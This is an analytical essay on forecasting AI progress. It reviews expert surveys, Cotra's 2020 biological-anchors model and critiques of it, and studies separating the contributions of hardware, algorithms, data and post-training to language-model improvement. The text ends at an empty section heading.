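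The dates the surveys predicted for human-level AI have not yet arrived. The researchers defined it as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2016 respondents gave it a 50% chance of arriving by the late 2050s, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a similar date, 2060, from a 2019 survey. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their colleagues surveyed a larger group in 2023 and got an earlier date, 2047.

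These survey answers depend heavily on the wording. In 2016, people asked when AI would have an even chance of taking over every task gave a median answer of 40 years, but people asked for the chance of this happening within 40 years said 30%. When the survey asked about every occupation instead of every task, the median rose from 40 years to 90. So even people who attach a probability to their forecast may not have a settled belief.

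### Half the hardware or half the algorithms

AI Impacts also asked the 2016 respondents how much less AI would have progressed over the previous decade if computing had become only five times cheaper, instead of 20 times. A fivefold drop in price is about half the actual drop on a logarithmic scale.

| Change over the decade | Median loss of progress | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| About half the fall in hardware costs | 50% | 64 |
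| Half the progress in algorithms | 50% | 59 |
| Half the effort on training data | 40% | 71 |
| Half the funding | 40% | 68 |
| Half the researchers' effort | 30% | 71 |

The experts therefore rated hardware and algorithms as equally important, but the losses they estimated were larger than we would expect if the two contributed independently. Suppose hardware independently supplied 60% of progress and software the other 40%. Halving hardware progress would reduce overall progress by 30%, and halving software progress would reduce it by 20%. These losses add up to 50%, as they would for any other split. The survey's two medians add up to 100%, which is what we would expect if hardware and software were perfect complements, so that halving progress in either one halved overall progress.

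Respondents may have halved the output just because the question halved the input, though the lower figures for researchers and data suggest that at least some of them gave it more thought. Each person saw only three of the five questions, and nobody can check the answers because they concern a hypothetical decade.

### Whether hardware has been easier to forecast

Forecasts about computing were more accurate than others in all three large studies. In Kott and Perconti's study, forecasts about sensors, cyberwarfare and command systems scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles. They calculated a 0.4% probability that a gap that large would arise by chance, or 3.5% if half-true forecasts count as wrong. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate, but couldn't determine why from their data.

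This is fairly good evidence that information technology has been easier to predict than tanks or hibernation. It is much weaker evidence about hardware versus software, because each study put chips, networks and programs in the same category. The closest thing to a comparison is in Kott and Perconti's information group, where sensing averaged 0.95 and command and control averaged 0.81. Command and control covers interpreting information and making decisions, so it probably depends more on software. The whole group has only 38 statements, so the difference could easily be luck.

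Some hardware forecasts have also failed badly. Moravec's 1976 prediction of computer prices was wrong by a factor of about 10,000, and the nanotube chips Kurzweil predicted never became common. The successful forecasts in Albright's study predicted that an existing trend would continue, which is easier than predicting how fast it will proceed.

It is still plausible that the price of computing is easier to forecast than the abilities of programs, because prices have a long measured history and new abilities don't. Some abilities in the 2016 survey arrived decades earlier than forecast, and others arrived later. None of these studies tested the idea directly. A direct test would require people who gave probabilities for both computer prices and AI abilities at the same dates. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast partly meets this requirement, because it states its hardware and software assumptions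 separately.

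## Cotra's 2020 forecast from computing power

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published her forecast in 2020 in a post titled *Draft report on AI timelines*. She estimated how much compute it would take to train a "transformative" AI model and when somebody could afford that much. Her median date was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. The report became a standard reference. Holden Karnofsky wrote on his blog Cold Takes that he found it the most informative forecast. The date is still far off, but several of the inputs can now be checked.

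A model counts as transformative if running many copies of it would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's 2022 guide to Cotra's report gives several reasons for treating compute as the binding constraint. Many successful methods were decades old and had started to work well only when researchers got more compute. Experiments also suggested that models improve predictably with more training compute. Finally, hardware use had grown far more than software had improved, with training compute up about 10 billion-fold since 2010 and algorithms only 44 times more efficient since 2012.

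### Six estimates of the compute needed

Moravec estimated how fast a computer must run to match a brain. Cotra needed the compute for training, so she asked how much calculation had gone into "training" the human brain. That question has several possible answers, which she called biological anchors and weighted by plausibility:

| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
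| Lifetime | One brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from brief tasks | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from longer tasks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from very long tasks | 10³⁷ | 20% |
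| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the chance that every anchor is far too low.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. For the lifetime anchor, she raised the straightforward estimate because engineers' designs are usually less efficient than nature's.

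The neural network anchors differ in their "horizon", roughly how much experience it takes to show whether a change in a model's behavior helped. This is almost immediate for a model that guesses the next word, but might take months for one that runs a company. Cotra's short horizons range from one second to about 17 minutes, her medium ones up to 12 days, and her long ones up to 32 years. Each thousandfold increase in the horizon raises the computing requirement about 300-fold. She considered the right horizon the largest uncertainty in the report.

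### One run of the calculation

The medium-horizon figure, 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, sits near the middle of the weighted range, so it will do for a simplified run.

Cotra assumed that someone would spend $1 billion on a single training run in 2025. In 2022 she estimated that a dollar would buy 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in 2025. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists the corrections behind that number: a better chip, discounts for big buyers and less idle time. Together they raise the estimate about tenfold, so her 2020 assumptions imply about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, or 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the whole run.

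She expected the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years and spending to double every two years from 2025. Better algorithms would halve the requirement every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. With 2.5 years for algorithms, the requirement halves twice between 2020 and 2025, to 7.5 × 10³³ FLOP. That leaves a shortfall of:

7.5 × 10³³ ÷ 4 × 10²⁶ ≈ 19 million, or about 24 doublings

Cheaper compute adds 0.4 doublings a year, higher spending adds 0.5, and better algorithms add 0.4, for a total of 1.3. At that rate, closing the gap takes 18 to 19 years, which gives a date of about 2044.

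Cotra's full model gives a later date because it includes limits that this run leaves out. She capped spending at 1% of the largest economy's output, expected computing prices to level off after a millionfold improvement, and limited algorithmic progress. She also spread her probabilities over all the anchors. The model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

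### Where the software estimate came from

For algorithmic progress, Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown, who had measured how much less compute later networks needed to match AlexNet. They trained each network until it equaled AlexNet's accuracy, which meant having the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of photographs. They calculated compute by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images and the number of passes through them. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet because it needed 22 times fewer passes and each pass took half as much calculation.

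That is a halving about every 16 months. Over the same seven years, the traditional pace of Moore's law would have made hardware only 11 times more efficient.

The 44-fold figure depends on details of the experiment. AlexNet barely improved in the last third of its training, and if its designers had stopped after 62 passes instead of 90, the saving would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that controls how quickly a network adjusts its weights, and this change alone often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

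Cotra's reasons for assuming slower progress appear in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander. Image recognition has a clear benchmark, and many researchers were trying to improve the score directly. They couldn't do that for transformative AI because nobody had built one, so progress would have to carry over from other tasks. Transformative AI might also require separate advances in vision, language and motor control. She also used Katja Grace's 2013 review of six fields, which Paul Christiano summarized for her as halving times of 13 to 36 months. She warned readers that she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress" of all the main parts of her model.

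These were sensible reasons, but Hernandez and Brown had also found evidence of much faster progress. In machine translation, the compute needed to reach the same result fell 61-fold in three years, halving every six months. They reported even faster gains in Go and the video game Dota, though each came from a single research group over a year or less.

The forecast depends heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms halve the computing requirement every 16 months, the simplified run gives 2039 instead of 2044. If they halve it every six months, as in translation, it gives 2031. Cotra had good reason to distrust a trend based on three years of data from one task, but translation was the closest of these tasks to language modeling, which has since produced the most general AI systems.

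### How the inputs turned out

Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model in a draft paper that he presented in March 2023, according to GovAI's *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He kept her method of estimating the training requirement. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that he added the possibility that AI would take over parts of AI research and so speed up its own development. Astral Codex Ten reported that he expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of human work to 100% in about three years, and that his changes to the model moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

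In February 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's measurements. Scott Alexander extended the comparison to Cotra's inputs on Astral Codex Ten. He found that both forecasters had come close on spending and the price of compute, but had expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while the measured figure was about 3 times. He estimated that effective compute had grown by a factor of 10.7 a year, compared with the expected 3.6.

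Crox's own figures differ slightly. He gives growth of about 12 times a year, from a four- to fivefold rise in physical compute and a threefold gain in algorithms. For Davidson's original model he gives only 2.5, which is also about what Cotra's long-run rates multiply to. Alexander's 3.6 may include the faster spending growth that Cotra expected before 2025, or it may be a mistake, since he gives the same number for the measured growth in physical compute. The error was therefore at least as large as Alexander reported.

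Cotra's hardware forecast for 2025 was accurate. Her 2020 assumptions imply that the largest training run would use about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶.

Other skilled forecasters did much worse on hardware. Hadshar reports that in a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024 to use $35 million of compute. That forecast was already wrong by 2023. The superforecasters also expected spending to double only every 8.4 years, and using their inputs in Cotra's model would move its median date to about 2090. They were closer than she was on algorithms, predicting that the compute needed would halve every 1.6 years, although their question covered only image recognition. Chip prices follow a long trend, but the number of chips in a training run depends on how much a few companies decide to spend. Cotra predicted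 their spending better by considering what a transformative model would be worth to them.

The simplified run can show how much each error matters. The table starts from the same 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 and swaps Cotra's long-run rates for the measured ones, first separately and then together:

| | Cotra's hardware growth (1.9 times a year) | Measured hardware growth (3.6 times a year) |
|---|---|---|
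| Cotra's algorithmic progress (1.3 times a year) | 2044 | 2036 |
| Measured algorithmic progress (3 times a year) | 2032 | 2030 |

Correcting software alone brings the date forward by 12 years, and correcting hardware alone by 8. This supports Alexander's view that a better estimate of algorithmic progress alone would nearly have fixed the forecast. But the hardware correction also matters. Cotra was right about the hardware level in 2025 and expected growth to slow from then on, whereas the measured rate comes from the years of rapid growth. If that rate continued until 2030, a single training run would cost about $150 billion even with Cotra's falling prices.

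Crox reran Davidson's model, and the date for AI that could do all human work moved from 2040 to about 2030. Epoch AI's new growth rates, to which Alexander attributes the change, moved the date only to late 2034 by themselves. Crox also judged that the AI systems of 2024 could already do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, so he cut the training requirement by a factor of 5,000. The two changes together gave late 2028. He then allowed for slower growth as costs rose, and the mean of his three scenarios was 2030.

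The 2.5% figure was a judgment that Crox admitted was hard to support with data. His fastest scenario, in which AI can do every job by the end of 2026, is about to fail.

### Yudkowsky's objection to the brain comparison

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2021 that nobody can work out from biology how much computing power AI needs. He thought brains and computers use computation so differently that one's needs are almost no guide to the other's. He also expected researchers to find new methods before the old ones became powerful enough. A reader in the 2026 discussion at Astral Codex Ten quoted his prediction of "an algorithmically different approach that eats computing power in a different way".

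Yudkowsky proposed a test on past data, which Alexander quoted in his 2022 review, *Bio Anchors*. If algorithms had become about 50 times more efficient since before deep learning, then methods from before deep learning should match any 2021 result when given 50 times the compute. Yudkowsky thought this was plainly false. Alexander understood him to be arguing that Cotra had accounted for ordinary improvement in algorithms but not for paradigm shifts.

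The test shows a weakness in using a halving time. The 44-fold figure describes improvements made after AlexNet had shown that deep networks worked. We can't infer from it how much compute an older method would need, or whether any amount would be enough. Cotra did consider breakthroughs that make an impossible task feasible, but her smooth trend covers only steady progress.

Alexander defended the anchors by arguing that they hardly affect the forecast date. The highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the date. Exponential growth also makes the date less sensitive to the anchors, as with Moravec's forecast. A requirement a thousand times larger delays transformative AI by about eight years at Cotra's growth rate, and by only three at the measured rate. This answers the worry that her anchors are inaccurate, but not Yudkowsky's doubt that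 they had any connection to the real requirement, because averaging six estimates removes errors only if at least some of them measure that requirement.

The lifetime anchor, which Cotra gave a weight of only 5%, already looks wrong. If algorithms improved threefold a year after 2020, the largest training runs passed that anchor's 10²⁸ FLOP in about 2024, but no transformative AI followed. This FLOP count is the computing power that 2020 algorithms would have needed to get the same results.

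David Schneider-Joseph, a reader, found another weak point, which Alexander highlighted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. To convert the brain's computing power into a requirement for AI, Cotra had to guess how efficient the algorithms of 2020 were compared with a brain. Schneider-Joseph says she estimated that they were about 300 times less efficient, give or take a factor of ten. Her evidence included comparisons between dialysis machines and kidneys, and between solar panels and leaves. These would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they contain almost no information about the software of 2020. In the earlier discussion, Alexander had replied that she also compared AI systems with animals that had similar numbers of neurons, which, if correct, means that part of her estimate did use evidence about AI.

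In the 2026 retrospective, Alexander wrote that no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky expected had occurred, and that progress had stayed smooth and measurable. Yudkowsky replied in the comments at Astral Codex Ten that such a shift had occurred. He pointed to inference-time compute, which lets a model reason for longer before it answers, and to reinforcement learning, which trains a model on whether its reasoning reached the right result. Both fall within deep learning, but Cotra's calculation covered only the compute for training a model of the 2020 type. He thought even a modest change within deep learning was enough to invalidate it.

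Alexander answered that he had expected something more drastic, partly because Yudkowsky had described other improvements as part of the existing paradigm. Alexander edited the passage slightly. Yudkowsky conceded that if even Alexander had misread him, his own writing was at fault.

Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error, and reasoning models are a good example of software that uses compute in a new way. But his published critique did not name these methods. He says he discussed them privately with Christiano in the 2010s and kept quiet to avoid drawing attention to them. Nobody can score a prediction he did not publish, and his published argument fits almost any important new method.

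### How much depends on a few inputs

Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, objected that the model's long calculations added little to a single assumption, that computing would keep getting cheaper. If it does, someone can eventually afford enough of it even to rerun evolution. He also put little trust in the forecast of algorithmic progress because Cotra had based it on one paper about image classifiers.

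On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander called Nostalgebraist's criticism "spiritually correct". He thought Nostalgebraist was wrong to focus on the price of computing, which had caused no trouble, but right that a complicated model could depend on one or two guesses. The model's forecast has changed widely with its inputs. The superforecasters' inputs give about 2090 and Cotra's about 2050, and one reader in the 2026 discussion recalled getting about 2030 with his own.

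Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, pointed out that Cotra used single values instead of ranges for two halving times, that of the price of computing and that of the computation algorithms need. This made the model's uncertainty too small. A range wide enough to include the six-month halving time in translation would have given transformative AI more than an 8% chance of arriving before 2030.

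The AI researcher Richard Ngo, replying at Astral Codex Ten, suggested that social pressure might have shaped the result. If Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, he said, she might have adjusted something else to keep a reasonable-sounding date. He meant unconscious bias, not dishonesty. As evidence, he noted that her 2022 update, which moved her median to 2040, listed about five changes, and none simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. The model could therefore easily have produced other dates. Alexander thought such bias unlikely, because only one suitable study of algorithmic progress existed in 2020 and Cotra's other inputs held up well. Ngo admitted that his suggestion was hard to test.

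Cotra has continued to find progress faster than she expected. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), she wrote that the software engineering forecasts she had made a month earlier felt "much too conservative".

### Whether the error counts against the hardware view

Cotra's forecast contains two claims about hardware, with different results. The first, that AI would keep improving as developers used more compute on methods like those of 2020, has held up well, though many people doubted it at the time. Her prediction of the size of the 2025 training runs is also among the best hardware forecasts on record, especially compared with the superforecasters' predictions from two years later.

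The measured rates weaken the other claim, that a forecaster can treat software as a modest correction to the hardware trend. Under Cotra's long-run rates, hardware supplies 69% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale, and software 31%. Under the measured rates, the shares are 54% and 46%. Hardware still contributes slightly more, but in the simplified run, combining the measured hardware growth with Cotra's rate for algorithms gives a date six years later than using the measured rates for both. This is evidence against using only the price and supply of chips to forecast when AI will arrive.

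The model multiplies hardware progress by software progress, as if algorithms would have improved at the same rate on the machines of 2020. It therefore can't show whether software advanced quickly because hardware did. If researchers needed large computers to find and test the new methods, part of the error in the software forecast was a failure to foresee what more hardware would make possible.

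## What made language models better: chips, algorithms or data

Cotra took her rate of algorithmic progress from image classifiers because nobody had measured it well for language models in 2020. Researchers have since published more than half a dozen estimates for language models, ranging from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. Much of the disagreement is about what to count as algorithmic progress. Better training text, a new network design and a way of teaching models to reason all reduce the compute needed for a given result, but they work differently, and some help mainly developers who can afford very large computers.

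### The statistical estimate

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Researchers measure how badly it predicts by its loss. A loss of 3 means that the model is on average as uncertain as somebody choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Experiments with transformers had found that loss follows a fairly simple formula:

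L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before. E is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is never entirely predictable. Researchers find the constants A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to real models. Ho and colleagues added time to it by assuming that each parameter and each token becomes worth more as methods improve:

L = E + A/(N × e^(aY))^α + B/(D × e^(bY))^β

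Y is the number of years since the starting date, and a and b are the rates of progress. Suppose a year of progress makes each token as useful as two were before, and each parameter as useful as one and a half. Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters (N) times the number of tokens (D), so effective compute triples.

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and preferred those that best predicted the loss of models left out of the fit. In their median estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every seven or eight months, or fell about threefold per year. From 2014 to 2023, that amounts to a reduction of about 22,000-fold.

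The 95% interval for the halving time runs from 1.7 to 22.5 months, so the nine-year gain would be anywhere from about 10¹⁹-fold to 28-fold. The team was skeptical of rates as high as the fastest in that range. Its collection contained no direct example of even a 10,000-fold gain. Somebody would have had to train a model with an enormous amount of compute in 2014 to provide one.

The compute used in large training runs grew about a million-fold over the same period, which accounts for roughly 60% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values to divide up the fall in loss, and credited 60–95% of it to larger models and more text and 5–40% to better algorithms. The share from algorithms was largest early on, at 44% between a 2012 network and a 2016 LSTM, compared with only 7% between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3.

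### How laboratories' choices distort the estimate

The formula assumes that every laboratory has equally good software in a given year. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) worked out how much this assumption matters. If the laboratory with the best methods collects only a modest amount of text because that is enough to beat its rivals, the data will link good results with small amounts of text. Fitting the formula to those data will understate the value of text and overstate the progress that came with time. If the best laboratories also train on the most text, the fit will make the opposite errors, because it will attribute to text some of the gains that came from better methods.

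The error can be large. In one set of simulations, Whitfill set the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% when better methods tended to be used with more text, and 93% when they tended to be used with less.

Controlled experiments provide some evidence about which case applies. When the methods stay the same and only the scale changes, β is about 0.37, whereas the fit by Ho and colleagues gave about 0.04. The rate of progress is the yearly effect divided by β, so if β is nine times too small, progress looks nine times too fast. Correcting the whole estimate this way would lengthen the halving time from eight months to six years and reduce the 22,000-fold gain to about threefold.

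Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attributed the difference to the sizes of the models they collected. A threefold gain is also hard to reconcile with experiments, which have found larger gains even in tiny models. But one plausible correction could reduce the method's estimate from 22,000 to 3, so the method can't settle the question, and Whitfill recommended more experimental work.

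### Taking a modern model apart

In a study first published in November 2025 and since revised, Gundlach and colleagues started with a small modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They swapped one component at a time between older and newer versions and measured how much compute the network needed to reach the same loss.

| Older version → newer version | What the component does | Gain on its own |
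|---|---|---|
| Normalizing after each layer → before it | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range | 1.87 |
| SGD → AdamW | Sets how training adjusts the parameters | 1.67 |
| Sinusoidal → rotary encoding | Marks where each token stands in the text | 1.44 |
| GeLU → SwiGLU | Sets how units respond to their inputs | 1.17 |
| Older → newer learning-rate schedule | Changes the size of the adjustments during training | under 1.05 |

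These gains don't multiply. Multiplying the separate improvements between an LSTM and the modern transformer would give a 21.7-fold gain, but the whole path gave only 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues expected four of the newer components to save a factor of 3.55 together, but measured a saving of 1.33. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The old engine might run far worse there than in a Model T, so the swap makes the modern engine look like a bigger advance than it was.

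Some improvements were too hard to test at this size, so the team took rough figures from other studies. It used a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, about 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens, and 3 for better datasets. Multiplying these by the 7.9 gives about 76. The statistical estimate of 22,000 is 290 times as large.

### Gains that grow with compute

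Most of the missing factor may come from improvements that are worth more on bigger machines. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, none above 29 million parameters. They fitted a curve to the lowest loss each design reached with a given amount of compute, C:

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The 1.9 is the estimated unavoidable loss, so each formula gives the avoidable part. The exponents matter most because they determine how fast that part shrinks as compute grows. Ten times as much compute cuts the transformer's avoidable loss by 19%, but the LSTM's by only 14%. A transformer with 2017-style components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's. The later refinements therefore made transformers somewhat better, but did not make them improve much faster with more compute.

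The two formulas can stand in for a swap test, with a small training run in one column and a very large one in the other. These are the avoidable losses:

| | 10¹⁶ FLOP | 10²² FLOP (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 3.36 | 1.33 |
| Transformer | 2.80 | 0.78 |

Hardware and software have nearly independent effects on loss. The transformer lowers loss by about 0.56 at either scale, and the extra compute lowers it by about 2.03 with either design. Compute therefore accounts for 78% of the total reduction whichever change is made first, well within the statistical study's range of 60–95%.

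The same four numbers look very different when converted to compute. To match the transformer, an LSTM needs about 15 times as much compute at 10¹⁶ FLOP, but well over a thousand times as much at 10²². Each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the one before, so a constant reduction in loss is equivalent to an ever larger reduction in compute. Much of the apparent conflict between the claim that compute produced most of the progress and the claim that software improved thousands of times over comes from whether progress is measured in loss or in compute.

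The second improvement that grows with scale was the correction of a mistake. With a fixed budget, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any extra compute on size. In 2022 a team at DeepMind found that size and text should grow about equally, and demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla. Gundlach and colleagues give formulas for both rules. For 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a 2023 compute budget, the rules produce:

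| | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's rule | 50 billion | 43 billion |
| Chinchilla's rule | 5.8 billion | 370 billion |

A developer who followed Chinchilla's rule could match the first of these models with 3.7 times less compute. By the same formulas, the two rules do almost equally well at 10¹⁹ FLOP, so a laboratory working at that scale would have had little chance of noticing the mistake in Kaplan's rule. The 3.7-fold saving applies only if developers would otherwise have followed Kaplan's rule, and it isn't clear how many did.

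At 2023's scale of compute, the move from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352 to software progress since 2012, the Chinchilla correction 3.7 and everything else about 2.6. Multiplying these factors gives a reconstructed total of roughly 3,360. The first two depend on scale, and together they make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. A developer with only 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained about 20-fold from software, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law implies for hardware over ten years.

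### Why the rate depends on the reference model

A gain that grows with compute has an odd consequence for anyone who wants to know how fast software is improving. Let the avoidable loss of an old design be a × C^(−p) and that of a new design b × C^(−q). To match a new model trained with compute C, the old design needs an amount C′ that satisfies:

a × C′^(−p) = b × C^(−q)

Solving for C′ and dividing by C gives the compute-equivalent gain:

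G(C) = C′/C = (a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1)

The gain is the same at every scale if the two designs have the same exponent, because the power of C is then zero, but it rises with C if the new design has the larger exponent. For the transformer and the LSTM, the power is 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39. The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, and 4.1^0.39 is about 1.7, so software would seem to improve by about 70% a year when measured against an LSTM, even if nobody changed the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues calculate about 63%.

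Measured against an ordinary transformer, the same series shows no yearly progress, only a constant gain of about twofold from using a mixture of experts. Neither result is wrong; they differ because the first compares each new model with a design from before 2017, while the second uses a design that developers still use.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) concludes that the eight-month halving is mostly an artifact of the statistical method, which counts the growing benefit of one old invention, the transformer, as a stream of new ones. The original study lends this some support. Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's gain separately, using a formula that barely allowed it to grow with scale, and got a factor of 8.4 at 10²² FLOP and 9.6 at 10²⁵. The newer experiments found a factor of 352 at about 10²² FLOP. If that is right, the original study's formula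 counted most of the transformer's contribution as progress over time.

"Artifact" may be too strong a word, because the saving in computing power is real. A developer who had to use LSTMs in 2023 would have needed a far larger computer. But the saving is poor evidence that researchers were still making discoveries at a steady rate. Today's developers also can't use it to predict how much they will save next year, since they already use transformers.

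### How far the small experiments stretch

The factor of 352 comes from experiments that ran for three days on eight graphics chips. The largest LSTM runs used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the team extended the curves to 10²² and beyond. In Epoch AI's 2026 review, Anson Ho calls this "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude and notes that the pattern of scale dependence might change at larger scales.

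Small errors in the exponents grow large over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues widened and narrowed the gap between the two exponents by 25% while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. This changed the total gain from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860. Scale-dependent changes made up most of the total in every case, so that conclusion is more robust than the estimate of the total.

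It may also be that nobody has tuned LSTMs properly, and that with the right settings they might improve faster with compute than these experiments suggest. Researchers took years to learn how to scale transformers, and hardly anyone has put comparable work into large LSTMs. Something similar happened with SGD, the older rule for adjusting parameters, which researchers long thought was inherently worse for transformers until one group found settings that left only a very small gap.

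### Data as a separate driver

Every network in those experiments learned from the same collection of web text, so they can't measure the effect of better data. Patel and Han's swap test of September 2026, which used up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, varies both the model recipe and the training text. The recipes range from GPT-2 (2019) to OLMo 2 (2025), an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The text collections range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, for which a trained program picked the most useful pages from a far larger crawl of the web.

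The comparison of models used ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, because losses are hard to compare when the training text changes. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvements in data had cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of improvements in model recipes had cut it by a factor of 3.7.

Multiplying these gives 44, but Patel and Han measured an improvement of 1.57-fold a year with both changes together, which compounds to about 15-fold over six years. For the components of the model, multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7, while the joint gain was 7.9. In both cases, multiplying separate results overstated the joint gain by a factor of nearly three. A total built up from a list of published improvements is likely to be too high for the same reason.

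The shortfall does not necessarily contradict Patel and Han's other finding, that data and design hardly interact. That finding concerned test scores rather than compute, and it came from experiments with a smaller budget and only one training run for each of the 49 pairings, so there could still be a good deal of overlap.

Patel and Han give several reasons not to apply their ratio to the largest models. A small model has little capacity to waste, so it gains a lot from clean text, whereas a large one may do better with more text of lower quality. Strict filtering also leaves less text, and a large model would have to train on it dozens of times. The results also depend on the test. The Pile, a later collection with many scientific papers, legal opinions and computer programs, did worse than OpenWebText, probably because that material doesn't help much with multiple-choice questions in ordinary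 English.

These public collections also leave out the data that companies have recently spent heavily on. Epoch AI's review notes that Surge AI, which supplies training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice environments for their models. Patel and Han's figure of 12.0 includes none of this, so data could have contributed more than that at leading companies. It could also have contributed less, if big models depend less on data quality.

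Ho argues in the review that better data must explain much of recent progress, because changes in design look too small. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If software improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient, but the two designs differ far less than that. He isn't sure that better data explains the rest either. Some of the studies that found very fast progress had tried to exclude models trained on other models' output, and he would expect that kind of training to bring some of the largest efficiency gains.

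### Training after pretraining

None of the experiments so far covers what developers do to a model after pretraining. Since late 2024, much of that work has been reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models.

Pretraining loss can't register these gains. It measures only how well the model from the first stage compresses text, as Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains. (This is the same Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer of Anthropic.) That makes it useful for separating the two stages. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's article, lists the pretraining loss of several OpenAI models beside their scores on a general index of capability:

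| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though the two had nearly the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had clearly the lowest loss of the four but scored 12 points below o3. Across Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, scores similarly rose from 130 to 140 with almost no change in loss.

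Epoch AI's review cites an estimate that the first reasoning models gained as much on hard science and mathematics questions as they would have from ten times the training compute. That is more than the 7.9-fold gain from all the changes between an LSTM and a modern transformer at small scale. Individual techniques applied after pretraining have usually improved performance as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30 would.

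Only part of this progress should be counted as software. Reinforcement learning takes additional compute, though companies publish too little about how much to calculate a reliable trend. Reasoning models also use far more compute for each answer. Ho suspects that reasoning training would have helped little on a model as small as GPT-2. If so, it is another improvement that needed large amounts of compute to be useful.

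Progress sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the best score on Epoch's own capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, when growth nearly doubled. That is five months before the first reasoning model, so either the date is imprecise or something else had already begun to help.

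Pretraining progress has since sped up too. OpenAI recently published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. We can't tell from the loss alone whether OpenAI used more compute, better methods or better text.

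### The estimates side by side

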